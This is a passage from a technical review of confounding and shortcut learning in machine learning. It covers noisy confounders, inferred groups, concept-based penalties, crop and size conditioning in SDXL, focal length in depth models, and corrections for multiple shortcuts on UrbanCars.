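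The researchers also replaced the word lists with sentence embeddings, which summarise each note in 384 numbers. Averaging still helped, but scores varied more with the shift (0.87 to 0.93, against 0.90 to 0.94 for word lists). With word lists, a regression can shrink the coefficient of "makeup" without changing that of "brooklyn", but a single number in an embedding may mix several kinds of content. An image backbone's features are more like embeddings than word lists.

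### Predicting the missing confounder

In their 2017 paper, Landeiro and Culotta assumed that the developer has a second set of users whose gender is known. The developer trains a gender classifier on that set, uses it to predict the gender of each user in the main training set, and then continues as before with the predicted genders.

They first simulated errors by flipping some of the known genders at random. They measured F1, which combines the share of predicted positives that are right with the share of actual positives found (1 is perfect). With correct genders, averaging raised F1 from 0.79 to 0.85 on test data in which the association had weakened. The gain shrank quickly as errors increased. With 20% of the genders wrong, the standard deviation of F1 across conditions rose from 0.028 to 0.062, so the classifier was much more sensitive to the confounder.

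Their actual gender classifier had an F1 of 0.784. Supplying its predictions without further correction was hardly better than ignoring gender.

### Attenuation

This happens because random errors in a variable make its estimated effect too small, and some of that effect is then attributed to correlated variables. Statisticians call this *attenuation*. Its size can be calculated in the first section's worked example, where the outcome was Y = S + Z, and the image content S and the confounder Z each had variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5. Suppose the developer has only W, which is Z plus a random error with variance q.

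1. S predicts 0.5 S of both Z and W. This leaves Z − 0.5 S, with variance 0.75, and W − 0.5 S, with variance 0.75 + q.
2. S alone predicts 1.5 S of Y, which leaves Z − 0.5 S.
3. The coefficient on W is the covariance of the remainders of W and Y, divided by the variance of W's remainder. This is k = 0.75 / (0.75 + q).
4. The coefficient on S is 1.5 − 0.5k.

| Error variance q | Coefficient on W | Coefficient on S | Share of the bias that remains |
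|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.125 | 25% |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 50% |
| 2.25 | 0.25 | 1.375 | 75% |
| No usable information | 0 | 1.5 | 100% |

The sample size does not appear in these formulas, so more data cannot reduce the bias. The same error leaves more bias when the image and the confounder are more strongly correlated. If S and Z had a correlation of 0.9, an error variance of 0.25 would leave 57% of the bias instead of 25%.

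Pfeuffer and colleagues found the same pattern with neural networks on their simulated images. They replaced the confounder Z with (1 − a) Z + a × noise and raised a from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. At each value of a, the bias in the image term stopped falling at some point as the sample grew to 25,600 images. The remaining bias rose smoothly with a, and at a = 1 it matched that of a network without the confounder. In the worked example, a small error (a = 0.2) would leave about 8% of the bias, and a = 0.5 would leave about 57%.

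The variation between repeated runs hardly changed with the noise level. A developer who retrains the model several times will therefore get similar estimates and no warning that they are biased.

Adjusting for a noisy confounder can be worse than not adjusting at all if its errors are related to the outcome. Suppose Z is smoking, and patients with worse disease under-report it, so the recorded value is W = Z − 0.5 Y. Rearranging gives Y = 2S + 2W exactly. The coefficient on S is now 2, further from the true value of 1 than the 1.5 from leaving smoking out.

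### Restoring the correlation

Errors also weaken the observed correlation between a yes-or-no confounder and the label. If half the users are women and a random 20% of the genders are wrong, the correlation between gender and city falls to 1 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.6 of its true value. Landeiro and Culotta's remedy, *correlation matching*, first estimates the true correlation r from the observed one, r′:

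r = r′ × √(1 + Vₑ / V_z)

Vₑ is the variance of the gender classifier's errors, estimated on users whose gender is known. V_z is the variance of the predicted genders minus Vₑ. In the example, Vₑ is 0.16 and V_z is 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09. The formula then multiplies r′ by 5/3, which exactly reverses the fall to 0.6.

The second step changes some of the predicted genders so that their correlation with city approaches r. The algorithm starts from the most probable gender for each user and flips one at a time if that narrows the gap. The idea is to flip the likeliest errors first. (The published steps sort users by descending confidence, which, taken literally, would start with the predictions least likely to be wrong.)

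Landeiro and Culotta compared this with dropping users whose predicted gender was uncertain. They also weakened the gender classifier by corrupting its training labels. The table gives the standard deviation of the city classifier's F1 across shifts, so a lower value means a more robust classifier.

| F1 of the gender classifier | Predictions used unchanged | Uncertain users dropped | Correlation matching |
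|---|---|---|---|
| 0.784 | 0.064 | 0.061 | 0.021 |
| 0.702 | 0.068 | 0.080 | 0.036 |
| 0.645 | 0.071 | 0.101 | 0.054 |
| 0.557 | 0.072 | 0.095 | 0.124 |

Matching with the best gender classifier raised F1 by 10 to 15 points under the most extreme shifts and did about as well as matching with the known genders, but with the weakest classifier it did worse than using the predictions unchanged. One likely reason is that the formula multiplies the correlation by about 7 at an error rate of 43% and by 10 at 45%, so a small mistake in the estimated error rate greatly changes the result. The flips also depend on the user's city, so after enough of them the "gender" column partly records the city.

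Averaging was less robust in a second task, detecting smokers. Matching and using the known genders both scored about 5 points below an ordinary classifier when the association did not change.

### Predicting the confounder from the same input

The gender classifier reads the same tweets as the city classifier, so its raw predictions add no information about the user. A sufficiently flexible city model could calculate them from the tweets. The training data therefore cannot determine how to split the weight between the supplied gender and the words that reveal it (see the first section). In Landeiro and Culotta's regression, the penalty biases the split toward the gender features. A large network trained jointly with a predicted confounder has no such bias unless the developer adds one.

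When possible, developers should predict the confounder from something other than the image. For example, predicting smoking from a patient's prescriptions would be safer than predicting it from the chest radiograph that the main model will use.

Low accuracy in a confounder classifier is sometimes harmless, because the input may contain little information about the confounder and so leave little to correct. In 2018 Landeiro and Culotta classified Yelp reviews as positive or negative and controlled for the reviewer's gender, again inferred from names. Controlling for gender made the results slightly worse. A classifier could barely predict gender from the reviews (F1 of 0.64), so gender could not have caused much omitted variable bias. Low accuracy may also mean that the classifier was badly trained, as in the corrupted-label experiment, where the main model could still detect gender from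 the tweets.

### Groups inferred from a model's errors

Every method described so far requires the developer to name the confounder. Pfeuffer and colleagues state that unmeasured confounding is outside the scope of their method and its competitors. Other researchers have tried to infer the unrecorded groups from the images and labels alone.

A common approach is to train an ordinary model and divide the training images into those it gets right and those it gets wrong. If the model relies on a shortcut, the shortcut works in the first group and fails in the second. A second model then learns only from features that predict the label equally well in both groups. This approach assumes that the first model relied mainly on the shortcut, and that assumption takes the place of measuring the confounder.

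Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, show with a small example why this assumption is unavoidable. Suppose 10,000 pictures of digits carry a label of 0 or 1, and both the shape and the colour of the digit help to predict it:

| | Colour matches the label | Colour does not match |
|---|---|---|
| Shape matches the label | 6,375 | 1,125 |
| Shape does not match | 2,125 | 375 |

Shape is right 75% of the time and colour 85%. The pictures come in equal numbers from two sources, but nobody recorded which picture came from which. Two histories fit the table equally well:

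- Shape determines the label with 75% reliability in both sources. Colour matches it 80% of the time in one source and 90% in the other, so colour is the shortcut.
- Colour determines the label with 85% reliability in both sources. Shape matches it 80% of the time in one and 70% in the other, so shape is the shortcut.

No algorithm can distinguish the two histories using only the pictures and labels, because both produce the same data. If the sources were recorded, the developer would only have to check which of the two percentages varied.

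Dividing the pictures by a model's errors doesn't solve this, because whichever feature the first model ignored will look stable. Suppose the first model relies on colour. Shape matches the label in 6,375 of the 8,500 pictures the model gets right and 1,125 of the 1,500 it gets wrong. That is 75% of each group, so shape looks stable and colour doesn't. If the first model had relied on shape instead, colour would have matched in 85% of both groups, and shape would have looked like the shortcut.

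Lin and colleagues confirmed this on two versions of a handwritten-digit dataset, one built with each of these recipes. In the test images, the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time.

| Test accuracy | Shape is relevant | Colour is relevant |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the relevant feature alone | 72.1% | 85.0% |
| Ordinary training | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Sources known | 66.4% | 84.7% |
| Groups inferred from a first model | 67.2% | 17.8% |

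Inferring the groups worked as well as knowing the sources in the first dataset but failed badly in the second. It succeeded in the first because colour was both the stronger cue and the wrong one.

Their Theorem 1 generalises the example. For any such mixture of sources, there is another process that produces the same images and labels but has different invariant features (features whose relation to the label is the same everywhere), including at least one that was a shortcut under the original process. Inferred groups may still succeed in practice, but the theorem implies that their success depends on a correct assumption beyond the data. That assumption is easy to defend for digits, because everybody knows that colour does not determine which digit it is, but perhaps nobody knows whether a faint pattern in a brain scan is a shortcut.

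### Auxiliary variables and proxies

Lin and colleagues' own method uses an auxiliary variable, such as the date of a record or the location of a satellite image, which need not be the confounder itself. One part of the method uses this variable to divide the data into groups, searching for the division that gives classifiers fitted to each group the largest advantage over a shared classifier. The other part searches for features that keep this advantage small. In their experiments, the method outperformed approaches without an auxiliary variable and came close to one that was given the true sources.

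This approach assumes that the shortcut's relation to the label varies with the auxiliary variable, while the relevant content's relation to the label stays the same. If every hospital has the same shortcut, dividing the data by hospital will not expose it.

The second half of the assumption also fails for confounders like age. In the worked example, suppose S and Z are correlated at 0.5 at one hospital and −0.5 at another. The best prediction from S alone is then 1.5 S at the first and 0.5 S at the second. The method would penalise S as unstable, although its true coefficient is 1 at both hospitals. Lin and colleagues rule this case out by assuming that whatever else affects the label is independent of the relevant content, but an omitted age effect violates that condition.

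A *proxy* is a recorded variable that stands in for the confounder, as a postcode might for income. It removes all the bias only if, among people with the same postcode, income is unrelated to what appears in the scan. Otherwise it removes part of the bias, like the noisy W in the attenuation example.

Two proxies can do better than one. Suppose W₁ and W₂ each equal Z plus an error, and the errors are unrelated to each other and to everything else. After subtracting what S predicts, W₂ has a covariance of 0.75 with both Y and W₁, because the errors add nothing to either covariance. The ratio of the two covariances is 1, which is the true effect of Z, and the coefficient on S is then 1.5 − 0.5 = 1. A questionnaire on smoking and a blood test for nicotine might have unrelated errors, but two predictions from the same radiograph would not, because they would tend to be wrong about the same patients.

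### Dictionaries of average features

Some vision models use the averaging formula from the first section without any recorded confounder. In one version, the developer runs an object detector over the training images, averages the features of all the objects in each class, and stores the averages in a list called a *confounder dictionary*. Another version sorts backgrounds into clusters and stores the average of each cluster. In both versions, the developer treats each entry as a possible value of z and averages the prediction over the entries, weighted by how common they are.

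This assumes that the real confounder takes a limited number of values, that each value resembles a dictionary entry, and that the entries contain nothing relevant to the label. The impossibility result applies here too. In the digit example, a dictionary of average colours and a dictionary of average shapes would be equally easy to build, and a developer could not tell from the data which one held the confounder. The developer has to decide this beforehand, as when clustering backgrounds on the assumption that they are irrelevant to the label.

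The calculation is also problematic with a dictionary, because the training data contain no information about how the label changes with z. The model combines every training image with the same complete list, so no image has a z of its own. In Landeiro and Culotta's data, by contrast, each training user has one gender, so the regression can compare men with women.

To save computation, developers often average the entries first and pass the result through the last layer once. If an image with features x gets the score w·x + u·z, the score after averaging is w·x + u·z̄, where z̄ is the average entry. The second term is the same for every image, so it acts only as an intercept. Some models avoid this by giving more weight to entries that resemble the image, but those weights act like P(z|x) instead of P(z), which restores the association between z and x.

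A dictionary can still raise accuracy by giving the network extra parameters or context. Retraining with random vectors in place of the dictionary's entries would show whether the content of those entries matters.

### Supplying the relevant concepts instead

A developer who cannot list the shortcuts may be able to list some of the concepts the model should use. In *Learning Concept Credible Models for Mitigating Shortcuts* (2022), Wang, Jabbour and colleagues supply these concepts, such as the shape of a bird's beak, and let the network add others only where they improve the prediction.

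Simply giving the network both the concepts and the image is not enough, because it can still put weight on a shortcut that goes along with a concept. Wang and colleagues therefore add the penalty

J = A + √(A² + B²),

where A is the sum of the absolute weights on the network's own features and B is the root of the summed squares of the weights on the known concepts. Suppose the prediction needs a total weight of 1 on the concept and the shortcut together. Putting all of it on the concept costs 1, splitting it evenly costs 1.21, and putting it all on the shortcut costs 2. The model therefore prefers the concept, but it can still pay for a feature of its own that adds something new. The researchers use the strongest penalty that does not significantly lower accuracy on ordinary validation data, so they need no images without the shortcut.

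A simpler version first fits a model to the concepts, then trains a network on what that model leaves unexplained. It can fail if a shortcut correlates with relevant content that the concepts don't cover, because the network may use either one.

Wang and colleagues replace measurement with two assumptions: the shortcut does not affect the concepts, and it adds nothing to the prediction once the concepts are known. They acknowledge that nobody can test either assumption without knowing the shortcut.

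A test of the method used photographs of 200 bird species, with concepts predicted by a separate network. The shortcut was the amount of image noise, which was deliberately linked to the concepts and, through them, to the species.

| Accuracy | Shortcut present | Shortcut removed |
|---|---|---|
| Image only | 75.7% | 55.8% |
| Concepts only | 71.6% | 72.8% |
| Image and concepts, no penalty | 76.0% | 69.7% |
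| Image and concepts, with penalty | 76.0% | 75.2% |
| Concepts first, then the remainder | 75.6% | 76.0% |

Both versions matched the image-only network's accuracy and lost almost no accuracy when the shortcut disappeared. The conditions were favourable because the researchers had trained the concept network on pictures whose noise was unrelated to species. When they included the shortcut in that network's training data, both versions still did relatively well, except at the most extreme setting.

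A harder test used chest radiographs. The network had to detect fluid in the lungs, and male sex had a correlation of 0.65 with the diagnosis in training. The concepts were the features of a network trained to recognise an enlarged heart. The penalised model did better than the alternatives across the test correlations, but every model got much worse as the correlation reversed. Sex predicted the diagnosis even given the concepts, which violates the second assumption. Hospitals record sex, however, so a developer could supply it as a control variable and keep the concepts for shortcuts that nobody has identified. Wang and colleagues did not test that combination.

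## Image generation and depth estimation: supplying crop, size and focal length

Developers of general image models usually know how each training image was cropped or resized, because their own software did it. Cameras also often store the focal length with the photograph. Developers have supplied such settings to models that generate images from text and to depth models, which estimate distances from a single photograph.

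### Cut-off heads and blurred pictures

SDXL is a diffusion model from Stability AI that generates images from text. *SDXL* (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023) traces two faults of the model's predecessors to the way developers prepare training images.

The first fault is cut-off objects. Networks train on batches of images of the same dimensions, so developers usually resize each picture until its shorter side fits, then keep a random section of the longer side. Many training pictures lose part of their subject this way, and the network learns to draw incomplete subjects. When Podell and colleagues asked two earlier versions of Stable Diffusion for a cat dressed as Napoleon, some of the cats were missing the tops of their heads. *Improvements to SDXL in NovelAI Diffusion V3* (2024) points out that cropping also makes captions wrong, since a picture of a monarch may keep the tag "crown"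 after the crop has removed the crown.

The second fault is blur. Enlarging small pictures to the training size blurs them, and the network learns to produce blurry pictures. Discarding the small pictures avoids this, but would have removed the 39% of SDXL's training images that had a side shorter than 256 pixels, the size used in the first stage of training.

SDXL keeps these images and supplies four numbers for each one as control variables: its original height and width, and how many pixels were cut from the top and left. The software encodes each number as a list of sines and cosines, joins the lists, and adds the result to the vector that indicates how much noise is left in the image. The network can then associate a missing head with the crop rather than with the word "cat".

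A newly generated picture has no original, so the user can enter any values for original size and crop. Entering a large original size gives a sharper picture. Podell and colleagues set both crop numbers to zero, which usually gives a centred, complete object.

An image with a crop value of zero can still have been cropped. Suppose the software resizes a 1,024 × 768 photograph to 341 × 256 and keeps a 256-pixel square. It can cut 0 to 85 pixels from the left, and if it cuts 0, it removes 85 from the right. However, only about 1 in 86 photographs of this shape gets a zero, whereas every square photograph gets one and loses nothing. The original size distinguishes the two cases, because a square original with zero crop must be complete.

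### The ImageNet comparison

Podell and colleagues tested the size input by training three generators on ImageNet at 512 × 512 pixels. They measured FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real images (lower is better), and the inception score, which is higher when images are easy to classify and cover many classes.

| Training | FID | Inception score |
|---|---|---|
| Small images discarded | 43.84 | 110.64 |
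| All images, no size input | 39.76 | 211.50 |
| All images, size supplied | 36.53 | 215.34 |

Discarding small images left only 70,000, and Podell and colleagues attribute the poor result to overfitting. Most of the rise in the inception score came from keeping the small images, but supplying the image size accounted for almost half of the total improvement in FID. The paper gives one result per model, so it is unclear how much these scores vary between training runs.

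There is no similar test of the crop input, only example pictures. In a user study, people preferred SDXL to its predecessors by a wide margin, but SDXL also had a network about three times as large and differed in several other ways.

The final version of SDXL depends less on the size and crop inputs. In the last stage of training, the developers grouped images by aspect ratio, so that cropping removed at most about 64 pixels. NovelAI uses this grouping instead of supplying crop coordinates. Podell and colleagues still prefer to supply the crop, because random cropping gives the network more varied examples.

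### Choosing one value for every image

Instead of entering a supplied confounder's actual value or averaging over its possible values, a developer can enter the same value z₀ every time, as when setting the crop to zero. In the first section's worked example, where the outcome was Y = S + Z, the prediction is then S + z₀. Its mean squared error is 1 + z₀², so this method never predicts better than averaging, which has an error of 1. In a model with additive effects, the two methods also rank cases the same way.

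A generator should use a chosen size instead of averaging over sizes. If half the training pictures were blurred, a generator that drew the size from its training distribution would produce blurred pictures half the time, when the user wants sharp ones. The chosen size can't contradict a true value, because a generated picture has none.

The best size to supply when generating an image depends on the purpose. *On Improved Conditioning Mechanisms and Pre-training Strategies for Diffusion Models* (2024) found that drawing sizes from the training distribution gave a much better FID than using one constant size. This is probably because FID measures how closely generated images match the whole variety of real images, including the poor ones. A user who wants one good picture doesn't need to match that variety.

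A fixed value can also change more than intended. The same paper reports that the size input can become entangled with the content of the picture, and that weighting the input with a cosine schedule greatly reduced this. Specifying an aspect ratio can harm quality if the requested subject rarely appears in that shape, because the network has few or no examples of the combination, as with the turtle that nobody photographed on land.

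### Later generators

Some newer models still use the technique. The generator in *Boosting Resolution Generalization of Diffusion Transformers with Randomized Positional Encodings* (2025) receives the original size, the crop coordinates and the size after resizing. *Lavida-O* (2025), a model that both interprets and generates images, receives the source resolution and crop coordinates as ordinary text, along with brightness, contrast and scores for visual appeal. It is unclear whether the leading commercial generators do the same.

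Lavida-O randomly drops each of these inputs during training, so a user can leave some out. Without a crop value, the model presumably generates from the whole mix of training images, including the cropped ones.

### One photograph, several distances

In a depth model, the supplied variable is the camera's focal length, which determines how large an object appears at a given distance. In a simple pinhole camera,

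height in the image = focal length × real height / distance.

Measuring the focal length in pixels gives the height in pixels. The table shows three situations that produce the same picture of a chair.

| Real height of the chair | Distance | Focal length | Height in the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 4 m | 1,000 pixels | 250 pixels |
| 1 m | 8 m | 2,000 pixels | 250 pixels |
| 2 m | 8 m | 1,000 pixels | 250 pixels |

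The focal length distinguishes the first row from the second. It cannot distinguish the second from the third if the camera is unknown, and it can never distinguish the first from the third. To tell those two apart, the network has to have learned how tall chairs usually are.

Suppose a developer trains a network only on photographs from the camera with a 1,000-pixel focal length. The network learns that a chair 250 pixels tall is 4 metres away. It predicts the same distance for a chair 250 pixels tall in a photograph from the camera with a 2,000-pixel focal length, although that chair is 8 metres away. It also halves all other distances for the second camera, and training on more photographs from the first will not correct the error.

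Training on both cameras without supplying the focal length doesn't solve the problem either, because the same picture can then be labelled 4 metres or 8 metres. If both labels are equally common and training minimises the squared error of the logarithm of distance, the best prediction is 5.7 metres, which is 41% too far for one camera and 29% too near for the other.

Taking logarithms of the pinhole formula gives

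log distance = log (real height / height in the image) + log (focal length).

This has the form Pfeuffer and colleagues assume, with one term for the image and one for the confounder. But here the developer doesn't have to estimate the confounder's effect, because optics fixes its coefficient at 1.

### Supplying the focal length or converting to a standard camera

*CAM-Convs* (Facil, Ummenhofer and colleagues, 2019) isolated the camera's effect by cutting ordinary views out of 360-degree images to simulate different cameras in the same rooms. On test images with a focal length of 64 pixels, a network trained at that focal length had a typical error (root mean square) of 0.38 metres, while one trained at 72 and 128 pixels had an error of 0.86 metres. Rescaling the training distances to a common focal length reduced this error to 0.39 metres.

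This rescaling does not account for differences in image size, so Facil and colleagues also supplied the camera's geometry. Their network receives each pixel's position relative to the optical centre and its viewing angle, which is the arctangent of the ratio of that position to the focal length. They add these values to the image features halfway through the network.

They trained this network on two image sizes and a range of focal lengths, then tested it on a camera with larger images and a wider view than any in training. Its average error was 17.7% of the true distance, compared with 36.9% for the same network without the camera inputs and 16.3% for a network trained on the test camera.

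Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Metric3D*, instead convert all the training data to a standard camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels. One version changes the distances:

1. Multiply each training distance by 1,000 / f, where f is the photograph's focal length. The chair 8 metres from the 2,000-pixel camera gets the label 4 metres.
2. Train an ordinary network on these labels. Both pictures of the 1-metre chair now have the same label, so they no longer conflict.
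3. For a new photograph, multiply the network's answer by f / 1,000. For the 2,000-pixel camera, 4 metres becomes 8.

The other version resizes the photograph by 1,000 / f and leaves the distances unchanged. The table compares the approaches after training on 55,000 images. Errors are fractions of the true distance, measured on three datasets not used for training.

| Average relative error | nuScenes (driving) | KITTI (driving) | NYU (indoors) |
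|---|---|---|---|
| No camera information | 1.00 | 0.568 | 0.584 |
| Camera inputs, as in CAM-Convs | 0.423 | 0.178 | 0.333 |
| Photographs converted | 0.197 | 0.097 | 0.210 |
| Distances converted | 0.213 | 0.081 | 0.212 |

Yin and colleagues think camera inputs do worse because they need more from the data and the network. The network has to learn the effect of focal length from examples, whereas the conversion builds it in. Yin and colleagues ran both methods themselves, so the comparison may favour their own.

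*3D-MOOD* (2025), which locates objects in three dimensions, argues instead that supplying the camera's parameters is more robust than converting to a standard camera. The choice seems to matter little in tests of current models with the true focal length. *What the Averages Hide* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) measured the share of pixels whose predicted distance was within a factor of 1.25 of the truth. It was 87.4% for UniK3D, which receives the direction of each pixel's line of sight, and 86.5% for DA3METRIC, which converts to a standard camera.

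### Estimating the focal length from the photograph

*Metric3Dv2* (2024) keeps the conversion and still needs the focal length of each new photograph. Other models don't need it as an input. According to the survey *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image* (2026), UniDepth infers the camera's geometry from the picture and uses it to estimate depth, while Depth Pro has a separate output that predicts the focal length.

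These models predict the confounder from the same image, as in the previous section, so they gain no new information. The image does contain some evidence of focal length, though. Doubling the focal length and stretching the scene to twice its depth would produce the same picture, but most rooms and cars don't have such proportions.

Jiang and colleagues tested seven models on 4,406 photographs of everyday scenes from seven datasets, with and without the true camera parameters. They counted an image as a failure if the predicted distance was within a factor of 1.25 of the true distance for fewer than half of its pixels.

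| Images that failed | Camera estimated | True camera supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Depth Pro | 44.0% | 31.4% |
| MoGe-3 | 23.8% | 7.7% |
| UniDepthV2 | 21.6% | 14.4% |
| MoGe-2 | 20.5% | 8.1% |
| FoundationGeo | 15.4% | 9.7% |
| UniK3D | 15.0% | 9.8% |
| MetricAnything (point-map version) | 11.2% | 9.0% |

Every model failed less often with the true values, so the estimates are an incomplete substitute.

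In *FoundationGeo*, Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tried to make the focal length input unnecessary. Their model did worst on four datasets whose focal lengths were rare in its training data, so they rendered 23,700 artificial images with varied focal lengths in the missing range. As a control, they rendered the same scenes with the focal length fixed at 1,320 pixels. On average, the share of pixels with predictions within a factor of 1.25 of the true value was 79.5% without the extra images, 78.9% with the fixed focal length and 80.8% with varied ones. On DIODE, one of the four datasets, the figures were 55.2%, 63.9% and 69.7%. Because 1,320 pixels is also in the missing range, comparing with the control may understate the benefit of covering that range.

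Varied training data can improve the network's estimate of the camera parameters, but the network still cannot distinguish between parameters that produce identical pictures. This is consistent with the table, where supplying the true parameters reduced FoundationGeo's failures by more than a third.

### Errors that remain with the right focal length

Liu and colleagues attribute most of the remaining error on the difficult datasets to unfamiliar focal lengths. Jiang and colleagues dispute this for some other models. They selected tabletop images on which most other models failed, then tested DA3METRIC and UniK3D with the true focal length. Both failed on 91% of these images, compared with 9% and 27% of the remaining images in that dataset. A wrong estimate of the focal length cannot explain these failures. The test does not apply to FoundationGeo, which calculates scale differently.

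The more likely problem is that the network misjudges how large things really are, as in the third row of the chair table. In 78.8% of all failures, the predicted shape of the scene was right and only the overall scale was wrong. A robot arm photographed the same tabletops from the same positions with and without objects on them. Averaged over 11 models, the failure rate was 49% for empty tables and 30% for tables with objects, whose usual sizes give a clue to the distance.

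In four recordings of boards covered with posters or other printed patterns, by contrast, nearly every model underestimated the distance, typically by a factor of about 1.8 to 2.3. Objects can be printed at any size, so the models may have relied on a misleading size cue. This comparison is weaker than the one with tabletops because the recordings with and without patterns also differed in camera movement.

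### Why these settings are easier to supply than age

The crop is hardly a confounder. For a photograph of a given shape, the software picks the crop at random, so it has no systematic connection with the subject. It is a nuisance variable whose effect the network can learn as cleanly as in a randomised experiment. Original size is harder to separate from the subject because nobody assigns it at random. If most pictures of some subject come from old websites, that subject will be correlated with small size.

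Focal length behaves like a confounder because it affects both the image and the distances consistent with that image, and in training data it often varies with the type of scene. Facil and colleagues trained a network without camera inputs on street scenes from KITTI and rooms from ScanNet. After they resized all images to the same dimensions, the network did as well as networks trained on each dataset separately. They explain that the datasets have no objects in common, since KITTI has no chairs and ScanNet has no cars. The network could therefore learn a separate scale for each kind of scene, much as the pneumonia model could use the hospital. When the scenes overlapped, resizing made the results considerably worse.

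Developers know in advance that focal length matters and exactly how it enters the pinhole camera formula, which is the same for every camera that fits the model. The effect of age on a disease, by contrast, has to be estimated from data and may differ between populations. Developers who supply age must also decide whether to keep a mediated effect, a choice that doesn't arise with focal length. It is also unusual to have a short, known list of settings, and developers of general image classifiers have no such list.

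Users of an image generator can enter any crop they want, but a depth model needs each photograph's actual focal length. Entering a focal length of 1,000 pixels for every photograph would reproduce the errors of the network trained on one camera. Averaging over focal lengths would also fail to account for differences between cameras.

### Missing or wrong metadata

Yin and colleagues read the focal lengths of Flickr photographs from the files' metadata, and the few structures they measured came out close to their true sizes. Metadata can easily become wrong, though. Halving a photograph's dimensions also halves its focal length in pixels, for example from 2,000 to 1,000. A chair 8 metres away shrinks from 250 pixels tall to 125, and a model that still receives 2,000 places it at 16 metres. Cropping the photograph would leave the focal length in pixels unchanged.

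With a standard camera, an error in the focal length changes every distance by the same percentage. Errors in the training metadata add noise to the labels but don't cause attenuation, because the developer fixes the coefficient on focal length instead of estimating it. For one dataset with estimated camera parameters, Yin and colleagues still took the precaution of leaving out a training term that depended on absolute distance.

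Correct metadata can also make results worse. On the tabletop images, supplying the true camera metadata to MoGe-2, MoGe-3 and two related models changed their average error from close to zero to an overestimate of about 20%, possibly because two errors had previously cancelled out. A single focal length also does not fully describe every lens. *UniDAC* (2026) reports that earlier methods, including UniDepth and Metric3D, do not work well on very wide-angle images.

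Without the focal length, models that require it cannot give distances in metres, and other models have to estimate it. A known length in the scene, such as the height of a door, can replace the focal length. Jiang and colleagues found that multiplying all distances in an image by the best single factor would eliminate 98.3% of failures. They calculated that factor from the true distances, so a factor based on one measured door would eliminate fewer.

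Known camera parameters can also be used to check a model's output. *IntriAdapt* (2026) compares the lines of sight implied by the output with those of the actual camera, then uses the mismatch to refine the prediction for that photograph, without measured distances.

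## ImageNet classifiers: many shortcuts and no complete list

Developers of general image classifiers, unlike those of image generators, rarely have a record of any likely confounder. ImageNet, a standard collection of web photographs in 1,000 classes, labels each picture with its class and little else. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when photographs contain several shortcuts and a developer corrects for only one. The title refers to an arcade game in which hitting one mole makes another pop up.

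### Cars, streets and cows

For their first test, UrbanCars, Li and colleagues pasted cars onto photographs of city or country scenes and put a second object beside each car. The network must classify each car as an urban type, such as a sedan, or a country type, such as a truck. In the training images, the background matches the type of car 95% of the time, and so does the object. A typical sedan stands in an alley next to a fire hydrant, and a typical truck on a forest road next to a cow. The two cues match the car independently, so both are wrong in only 1 image in 400. In the test set, neither cue predicts the type of car.

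A network trained in the ordinary way reached 97.6% accuracy on the training mixture of images. Its accuracy fell to 82.3% when only the background was misleading, to 86.4% when only the object was, and to 28.4% when both were.

Li and colleagues then tried methods that use recorded labels for the background, the object or both. The table covers three of them: separate classifiers, subsampling, and retraining only the last layer. (The paper reports drops in accuracy, from which the accuracies here follow by subtraction.)

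| Method and labels used | Training mixture | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 97.6% | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% |
| Separate classifiers, background | 94.7% | 96.9% | 67.7% | 69.5% |
| Subsampling, background | 92.6% | 93.9% | 56.2% | 56.8% |
| Last layer, background | 97.4% | 87.6% | 83.8% | 38.5% |
| Separate classifiers, object | 94.2% | 58.1% | 97.0% | 58.4% |
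| Subsampling, object | 93.1% | 32.9% | 95.6% | 30.7% |
| Last layer, object | 97.4% | 78.3% | 88.8% | 32.5% |
| Separate classifiers, both | 89.0% | 86.8% | 88.0% | 89.4% |
| Subsampling, both | 71.1% | 66.4% | 70.8% | 64.8% |
| Last layer, both | 89.7% | 79.0% | 82.8% | 44.5% |

When given labels for only one of the two cues, every method became more accurate on images where that cue was misleading and less accurate on images where the other cue was. Subsampling by object caused the largest loss, cutting accuracy on images with misleading backgrounds from 82% to 33%. Li and colleagues conclude that the methods make models rely more on the unlabelled shortcut.

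The last column is more favourable to correcting for a single cue. Doing so always raised accuracy on the images where both cues were misleading, which were the hardest for the uncorrected network. With labels for both cues, separate classifiers were about equally accurate on every kind of image. Subsampling by both cues was much less accurate overall, because balancing all eight combinations of car, background and object leaves only 1% of the images.

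### Why correcting for one cue exposes another

Suppose the shape of a car gives odds of 9 to 1 for its true type, and the background and the object each give odds of 19 to 1 for the type they usually accompany. The network multiplies these odds. For a truck in an alley beside a cow, the odds for "country" are 9 × 19 / 19, or 9 to 1, so the network classifies the truck correctly.

If the developer corrects for the object, the odds become 9 to 19 and the network classifies the truck as urban, because the alley has the same weight as before and the cow no longer offsets it. For a truck in an alley beside a hydrant, the corrected odds are about 1 to 2 instead of about 1 to 40, which is still wrong but less so. After correction for both cues, the odds are 9 to 1 for every truck.

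A larger drop on misleading backgrounds therefore doesn't prove that the network relies more on the background. Reliance can really increase, though, if the background and the object also occur together for reasons unrelated to the label. For example, hydrants stand on streets whatever car is parked there. Suppose an outcome follows Y = S + B + O, where S is the car's shape, B the background and O the object, all with variance 1. B and O have a correlation of 0.8, and S is unrelated to both. If the developer erases the objects from the images but leaves the labels unchanged, the background's coefficient rises from 1 to 1 + 1 × 0.8 = 1.8, by the product formula in the first section. Supplying the object as a control variable would keep the coefficient at 1.

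*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) analyses what happens, with any number of cues, when a correction removes a cue that was cancelling another. Its linear model assumes that the cues are independent given the label and that a correction removes a cue's influence completely. An image whose relevant content is intact gets the right label if that content and the helpful cues together outweigh the misleading ones. Correcting for one more cue therefore cannot lower accuracy on the worst combination of cues, though it can lower accuracy on others. The UrbanCars results fit both predictions.

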